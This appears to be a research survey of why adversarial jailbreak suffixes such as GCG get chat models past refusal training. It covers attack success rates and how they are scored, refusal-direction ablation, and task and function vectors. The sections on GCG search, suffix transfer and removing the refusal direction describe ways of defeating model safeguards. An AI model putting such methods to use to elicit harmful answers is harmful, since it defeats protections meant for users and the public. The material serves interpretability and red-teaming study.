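# Jailbreak suffixes as competing task representations in language models

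## What an adversarial suffix is and how refusal is measured inside a model

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to make a chat model comply, even though its developers trained it to refuse such requests. These strings are found by automatic search and are usually meaningless to people. A prompt that gets past refusal training is called a jailbreak. Suffixes became a standard research subject in 2023, and researchers understand how often they work better than why. A suffix that works may give the model a different task, much as an ordinary instruction at the end of a prompt does. Or it may only stop the refusal, so that the model does what the request asked. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from both the model's replies and the activity inside the model that precedes them.

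### The layout of a chat prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Software joins the messages into this sequence and marks off the parts with special tokens fixed by the developer. For the harmless request "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health," the sequence usually opens with system text, which holds the operator's standing instructions, followed by a marker for the user's turn and then the request. An attacker's suffix would sit directly after the request, inside the user's message. The chat template tokens come next, closing the user's message and opening the model's reply. The model then writes the reply one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before computing the next.

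Only the chat template tokens separate system instructions from user text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the architecture does not divide the two and processes both with the same mechanism. The template tokens at the end of the prompt are the last positions the model processes before it picks the first word of its reply, and most measurements of refusal come from these positions.

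### How the search works, and how far one suffix reaches

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, swaps the tokens of a suffix one at a time until the model is likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is". It uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will help. The objective covers only the first few words of the reply.

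A suffix found for one request often works on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They optimised each suffix against a single harmful request, then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. A suffix that works on many requests it was not optimised for is called a universal suffix. Any account of how suffixes work has to explain why a string tuned to one request affects others.

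### Two ways of scoring a jailbreak

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack, and it depends on how researchers score the replies. The older of the two main methods searches each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success when it finds none. The other uses a judge, usually a second language model or a trained classifier, to decide whether the reply is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods because a reply without a refusal phrase can still be incoherent or innocuous.

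The two methods can disagree widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. Their judge was Qwen3-30B. It gave refusals a score of zero and rated other replies for how specific and convincing they were. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, also drew on AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The GCG results from both:

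| Model | Success by refusal phrases | Success by judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 18% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 28% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0% | Tan and colleagues |

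Some of the gap is due to error. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested hand-written attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found a success rate of 40.8% when they checked for refusal phrases and 18.4% when they used a judge. Their phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals that the model wrote with curly apostrophes and counted them as successes.

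Refusal phrases and the judge can also disagree because the model does a different task instead of refusing. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by refusal phrases and 2.7% when measured by the judge. When the researchers read 50 selected replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Something similar can happen with suffixes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal GCG suffix led Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B to give complying answers on unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. On the requests used to build the suffix, their harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.286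 for Llama-3.1-8B. A phrase count would record most such replies as successful jailbreaks, even though the suffix displaced the request along with the refusal.

Judges have faults too. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found that changing only the judge could move the reported success rate by up to 82 percentage points. Their alternative gives a model only the reply, has it reconstruct the request that the reply answers, and compares the result with the original request and with similar decoys. A reply about fitness tips would fail that test even if it sounded willing. Judges can also miss real successes. *JailMeter* (2026) found that the widely used StrongREJECT method caught only 25.71% of them on one set of labelled replies. The best of four judges in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one comparison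 and 90% in another.

A suffix that needs many attempts should be compared with the bare request sent just as many times, because refusal is probabilistic in models like Llama 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues sent that model each of the 50 requests 100 times with no attack. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that the judge found harmful. When each request was sent only once, none got either kind of reply.

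### Success rates on newer models

GCG still works on small open models, but its success rate varies widely. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested it on five chat models of 7 billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Success ranged from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on Mistral, with 40% on Llama 2 and 45% on Qwen2.5. Transfer between models was just as uneven. Suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna when the researchers tried each string both before and after the request, but no suffix made on the other four models worked on Llama 2.

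These models date from 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues report the lowest judged figure in the table, 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, although the rate rose to 12.3% on requests for harmful code. They attribute the decline to model size, but their three models come from three developers and they kept the search short to save computing time, so size is only one possible explanation.

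The evidence for closed frontier models is indirect, because outsiders cannot compute gradients on them and have to transfer strings optimised on open ones. Hofer and colleagues did this for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B for a single task worked 61.3% of the time on that model but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transfer to Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat higher, at 7.7% for strings built to work across tasks. Prompt injection has a different aim from jailbreaking, so these figures are only weak evidence about jailbreak suffixes.

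A survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested an attack related to GCG, though not GCG itself. The attack optimises part of the prompt token by token. It succeeded on 91 to 97% of requests to four older models, on 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none for o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Xu and colleagues describe a generational improvement, but the same attack reached 95% on Qwen3-235B, released in 2025. This suggests that the developer's safety training matters at least as much as the release date. Nearly all research on the mechanism uses open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, where suffixes succeed often enough to study and anyone can read the activations, so its findings may not hold for frontier models.

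### The residual stream and attention

Inside the model, each token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. For the word "yoga" it starts as a fixed embedding of that token, and every layer then adds its output. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

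The second term, the MLP, is a small network that works on each position by itself. The attention term looks back over positions 1 to $i$, and it is the only route by which information passes from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads. Leaving normalisation aside, head $h$ copies from position $i$ to a later position $j$ the vector

$$Y_{i\to j}^{(l,h)} = A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}\, x_i^{(l)}\, W_{VO}^{(l,h)},$$

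where the matrix $W_{VO}$ fixes what the head copies and the weight $A_{j,i}$ fixes how much. At each position a head's weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to a suffix gives less to something else. At the final chat template token, one head might draw mostly on "three benefits" and another on "yoga". The vector that results there determines the first word of the reply. Whatever a suffix does to that word, it does through attention heads that read from the suffix's positions, directly or by way of tokens in between.

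### Tools for intervening

Reading a model's activations shows what correlates with refusal. To find what causes it, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe how it replies.

Attention knockout stops one part of a prompt from attending to another. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the corresponding weights zero, and then counted how many previously successful jailbreaks failed. If the template tokens could no longer attend to the yoga request, for example, the model would have to answer without direct access to what the user asked.

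Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair had the same harmful instruction but only one had jailbroken the model. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. If the failed prompt then succeeds, the copied activations were enough to produce the jailbreak. Knockout tests whether a connection is needed, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

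Head ablation removes the effect of a single attention head, usually by replacing its output with zero or with an average over many prompts. If the model then refuses less often, the head contributed to refusal. Other heads may partly compensate for the loss, so a small effect is hard to interpret.

Steering adds, removes or rescales a chosen vector in the residual stream. In work on refusal, the vector is nearly always some version of the refusal direction. Research on how prompts set tasks also uses steering. Inserting a task vector or a function vector can make a model carry out a task that isn't in its prompt.

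### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues obtained this direction by subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two average activations,

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

at every layer $l$ and every chat template position $i$. This gives many candidate vectors. With 32 further instructions of each kind, they picked the one candidate that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

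Removal is a projection. If $\hat{r}$ is the chosen vector scaled to length one, each activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ points along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much. In two dimensions, with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, which removes the refusal component and leaves the other unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at all layers and positions so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere. To cause refusal, they added $r$ at all positions, but only at the layer it came from.

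The paper reports tests on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. The models also refused harmless instructions when the direction was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined a request about yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. In Qwen 1.8B, the one adversarial suffix studied suppressed the direction.

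This one direction did not fully control refusal in every setting. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests from the HarmBench test set when it ran without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% when the prompt was included. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

The refusal direction can also be used to measure how closely an activation aligns with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by taking the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use a measure that needs only the model's first prediction. They add up the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", then take the logarithm of that sum and subtract the logarithm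 of all the remaining probability. Both measures can be computed before the model has written anything, but neither shows whether the answer that follows would be on topic.

### What later work has revised

Wang and colleagues extended the 2024 result to 14 languages. A direction taken from English prompts removed refusals in the other languages too, as did directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. In languages other than English, the models often separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly, which weakened the refusal signal. A model can therefore have a working refusal mechanism that a given prompt does not trigger.

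Two papers give evidence against the claim that there is only one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimisation to search for sets of directions and found cones in which every direction strengthens refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative coefficients. The cones had up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability or information. Steering along any of these directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. A single direction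 can therefore still be used to control behaviour, but removing it may not remove everything that supports refusal, and a suffix that leaves it unchanged could be acting on another part of the cone.

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in content as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction can reflect both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* therefore contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates harmfulness from refusal, with a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model continued to represent the request as harmful. A drop along the refusal direction therefore does not prove that the model has lost track of what the user asked for.

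## How a language model represents the task a prompt sets

A suffix can set a task inside a model only if the model represents tasks separately from the words that describe them. Most research on this uses simpler prompts than jailbreaks. For example, the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →" contains no instruction, yet a language model will usually continue it with "light". This is called in-context learning, in which the model does a task set by examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Since 2022, researchers have traced it to particular attention heads and to vectors that they can move from one prompt to another.

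### Induction heads

The simplest mechanism only copies. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Two attention heads in different layers produce this continuation:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
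2. At the second "cat", the head in the later layer gives most of its attention to positions whose preceding token was "cat". It therefore attends to "sat".
3. The same head copies what it finds there, which makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The later head is the induction head. In general, it completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The rule works for any A and B, even in sequences that never occurred in training, so researchers identify induction heads by testing them on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

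Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training and found that this measure improved abruptly early on, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved with them. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and they called it preliminary and indirect.

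Literal copying can't produce "light" in the antonym prompt, because the word does not occur there. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads match loosely, treating similar tokens as the same, and they found induction heads that also completed more abstract patterns. But to continue the antonym prompt correctly, a model has to use the relation between the words in each pair.

### Task vectors

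Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model stores that relation in one place. Write $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the new input and $T$ for the model. Their hypothesis was that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S)),$$

where $\theta(S)$ is a single vector computed from the examples and $f$ applies it to the input. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the vector would stand for something like "give its colour", and the rest of the computation would apply that to corn.

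The two parts are mixed in an ordinary run because the final arrow can attend to the examples and to "Corn" in every layer. Hendel and colleagues separated them using two runs. First they ran the model on the examples with a dummy input, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. This vector could not contain the answer for corn, since corn was not in the prompt. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved vector, so the remaining layers could use only the vector and the word "Corn".

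They tested this on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, using seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without the vector or the examples, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. Vectors for the same task also stayed similar when the examples and dummy input changed.

A further experiment put two tasks in conflict. The prompt contained examples of one task, and the researchers inserted the vector of another at the final arrow. LLaMA models then mostly did the inserted task:

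| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 96% | 95% |

Hendel and colleagues directly overwrote one activation at one position, and it outweighed several examples in the prompt. This is a close precedent for the idea that a suffix displaces the task in a request. A suffix, however, acts only through attention, and the request remains in the prompt, where the same heads can attend to it.

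### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues built a similar vector from the attention heads that carry it. They first tried a cruder version, averaging the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and adding the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given a word and no examples, the model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

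To isolate the part that mattered, they scored every attention head. The procedure for antonyms goes as follows.

**Average.** Run the model on many antonym prompts that it completes correctly. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, record the output $a_{\ell j}$ at the last token and average it over the set of prompts $P_t$:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

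Shuffling the answers corrupts the examples, so that the prompt becomes "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →". The words are the same, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relation, and "light" becomes less likely.

**Score each head.** Run the corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ again, but replace the output of one head with its antonym average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

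$$\mathrm{score}(a_{\ell j}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "light" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head would score 0.15 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's scores over prompts and tasks, so they used the same heads for every task.

**Sum the top heads.** Add up the antonym averages of the highest-scoring heads. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the researchers used ten of them. The sum is the function vector for antonyms,

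$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads.

Researchers then add the sum, $v_t$, to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt, which contains a word but no examples. They add it at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

Todd and colleagues report the average accuracy over six tasks, which included antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

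| Model | Shuffled examples, without vector | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples, without vector | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The plain average of the residual stream did much worse in GPT-J, at 9.5% without examples.

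The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of X 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding function vectors in late layers had far less effect, which suggests that they start a computation that the following layers have to carry out.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

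The ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads would do much the same on such prompts, so the two kinds could be the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 open models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on how well it fit each kind and took the top 2% on each score.

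In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Still, in most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and a typical induction head ranked about as high by function-vector score. This makes ablation hard to interpret, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information.

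Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations twice. In the first round, they removed either the top induction heads or the top function-vector heads, regardless of overlap between the two groups. Accuracy on tasks set by ten examples fell in both cases, but it fell more without the function-vector heads. In the second round, they spared any head that was also in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

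The conflict with the 2022 result comes largely from the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt also computed the difference in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token, and by that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads seem to help a model predict long texts, but that is poor evidence that they determine which task the model performs.

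The two kinds of head are also connected through training. In saved checkpoints of the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the more effective function-vector mechanism develops, but this does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider whether the heads in transition do both jobs, but this fits less well with the damage from removing function-vector heads that score low on induction.

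This makes function-vector heads a better place than induction heads to look for any task that an adversarial suffix sets. An explanation based on induction would have to involve copying, such as repeating a pattern that the suffix contains or starts.

### Whether instructions and examples set a task in the same way

A jailbreak suffix usually contains no input-output pairs, so it resembles an instruction more than a set of examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method of Todd and colleagues to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another kind of corrupted prompt. They used token strings sampled from the model, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks, each about as long and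 as probable as the real instruction.

In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%, over about 50 simple tasks. The top 20 heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and only four in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. The heads for instructions also had lower scores, which suggests that more heads contribute.

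Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which could mean that they carry different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain came from the size of the intervention. Davidson and colleagues got clearer evidence by crossing the two methods. They took the heads they had found with instructions and averaged those heads' outputs over prompts with examples, then did the reverse. The first combination generally lost less accuracy, so heads important for instructions also play some part in reading examples, but the reverse is less true.

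In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more overlap between instructions and examples in a different set of heads. They translated each head's output into words by applying the model's own output layer (the logit lens). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head gave words like "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries with their capitals. Yang and colleagues call heads of this kind lexical task heads. On average over 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

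To test whether the shared heads did the same job for instructions and examples, researchers averaged the heads' outputs over one style of prompt and inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while averages from a related task, naming the currency, did not help. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. They were also less active on prompts the model answered incorrectly, and strengthening them corrected some errors.

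The two results are compatible because the tests select different heads. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues chose them by vocabulary, and a head needed only one of its ten top words to describe the task in at least 10% of the prompts. A model may well have a partly shared representation of the task, with separate routes to it from instructions and from examples.

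A test that looks only at the example-derived heads of Todd and colleagues could miss a suffix that leaves those heads unchanged but sets a task through heads that respond to instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out the same problem in monitoring, where a detector built from one way of presenting a task may miss the task when someone disguises it.

### How the parts of a prompt add up

A prompt with ten examples still yields one function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the examples combine, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to one example and the new input, and extracted a function vector $v_i$ for that example alone. They repeated this for each example and then fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum,

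$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

with one weight per position, the same for every prompt in a batch. The fit was close. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When the researchers inserted the sum into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the effect of the real vector.

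The weights depend on attention, which favours examples that identify the task. The pair "put → put" could illustrate the past tense or plain copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. In one set of ten-example prompts, the three unambiguous examples received 32% of the attention on the examples when each example was processed in isolation, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones. Most of the improvement in the function vector came from this shift in attention. Changes in what the heads copied had less consistent effects.

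If this also holds for text other than examples, a piece of text could influence the task roughly in proportion to the attention it receives from the right heads. However, Wang and colleagues tested only short, discrete tasks, and they note that the sum describes how the vector forms. Tasks may still compete in later layers, which matters when one prompt sets two tasks.

What added text does to a single attention head can be written exactly. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from the fact that a head's attention weights sum to one. Let $u'$ be the output that the head would give if it could not attend to the added text. With the added text visible, its output is

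$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt and $b$ is what the head copies from the added text. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the added text, $w$ is 0.7, and everything it copies from elsewhere shrinks by 30%.

Xiong and colleagues derived this identity for examples, but it holds for any stretch of text, including a suffix. A suffix that draws a head's attention therefore always weakens what the head takes from the request and adds content of its own. An explanation in which the suffix sets a new task relies on $b$, while one in which it only distracts from the request relies on $w$. The identity doesn't determine which of the two produces a jailbreak. It also describes only one head in one layer, and by the later layers the head's inputs have already changed.

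### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The early experiments used tasks such as antonyms and capital cities, with answers of a word or less. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single task vector has a built-in limit. They analysed a simplified transformer and concluded that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. If the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, the columns of $Y$ are the outputs and $\beta$ holds the blending weights, then the model's estimate of the mapping from inputs to outputs is

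$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that its output always lies along the single direction $Y\beta$, whatever the input.

Such a matrix can't swap two vectors in general. Suppose it turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Both outputs lie along the same direction, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to $y$ then gives $c^2x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The only possible swaps are copying, where $y = x$, and reversal, where $y = -x$.

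Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten examples. They combined tasks with their inverses, so that one prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b":

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
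| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The one-direction columns show lower to upper case, English to French and singular to plural. Changing case is the clearest test because the model did it perfectly from examples. With the task vector, it produced the right letter, but the case was almost random. The translation result is harder to interpret because accuracy also fell when the examples were present. Accuracy stayed high on copying and antonyms, as the theory predicts if antonyms behave like reversal. The proof applies to a transformer with linear attention, so the agreement with Llama 7B supports the explanation but does not prove it.

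Fixed vectors also work less well on more complex tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared several methods on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fixed vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples on word-level tasks and on changing text to upper case, but fell short on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning about the input. The researchers got better results by storing average values of both $w$ and $b$ for every head and applying them at many positions. The effect then depends on the current input, because $w$ rescales what the head has just computed. Only a few positions and layers mattered, but they differed from task to task.

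A model may also spread a task over several layers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as linear regression. With a suitable prompt format, a task vector cut the error to about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. But the vectors were often weak, and in deeper models the task information seemed to be spread across layers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual methods fail for an artificial language of nested brackets, whose long-range structure cannot be summarized compactly.

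A jailbreak could still work through a task vector. The task "agree and answer the request" is not a swap and may be simple enough for one vector to represent. But the strongest results on task vectors concern one-word answers, whereas a harmful answer can run to several paragraphs and has to follow the details of the request. A vector might explain why the model complies, while the content of the answer still comes from the request.

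### Vectors that steer without being readable

Researchers can interpret some task vectors by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary. When Hendel and colleagues did this with LLaMA 13B, the top ten words for the French-to-English translation vector included "English", which was not in the prompt. It would be useful if researchers could identify the task that a suffix sets in the same way.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows that projecting a function vector onto the vocabulary often fails to reveal the task. The study covers 12 tasks in each of six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf computes function vectors more simply than Todd and colleagues, by taking the average residual stream for prompts with examples and subtracting the average for prompts without them. Even vectors that steered the model with more than 90% accuracy gave mostly meaningless word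 fragments.

Nadaf also checked whether the logit lens could find the correct answer in the model's activations before any steering. In ten of the 72 combinations, steering succeeded but the answer was almost never among the top ten words at any layer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adding the vector for capital cities at layer 4 produced the right capital 88.0% of the time, but the logit lens found it for only 5.6% of inputs. A small neural network trained to decode the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so some of the information was present in a form that the output layer does not decode. In the other five, none of the methods found the answer.

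A suffix could therefore set a task that leaves no recognisable words in the activations, so failing to find such words would be only weak evidence that it set no task. Geometric similarity is also a poor guide. Nadaf extracted vectors from eight wordings of each task and tested each vector on the other wordings. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in how well one worked in place of the other. A resemblance between the activations under a suffix and a known task vector would not by itself show that the model was doing that task.

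## What happens when one prompt sets two tasks

An adversarial suffix can displace the task in a request only if tasks compete when a prompt sets more than one. Researchers have tested this with harmless tasks, such as adding numbers, translating them or writing in a required format. The model might blend the tasks, giving each some weight in its activations. One task might suppress the other, so that only one affects the reply. Or the model might represent both and choose between them with a separate mechanism, such as one that tracks whether an instruction came from the system or the user.

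### Prompts that mix examples of several tasks

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts whose examples came from several tasks. In one set, every example added two numbers, but some gave the sum in digits and others in English, French or Spanish words. There were 20 examples of each of the four tasks, mixed in random order. The prompt ended with "91 + 83 →", which had four correct answers. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation before it writes anything, so the researchers could see how it divided probability among the four answers.

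For one such prompt, Llama 3 70B gave the correct answers for the four tasks probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, compared with 25% each for an even split. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also spread probability over at least two tasks in all four sets of tasks that the researchers tried. The probabilities often didn't match each task's share of the examples. When some examples named a country's capital, some named its continent and others wrote its name in upper case, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital.

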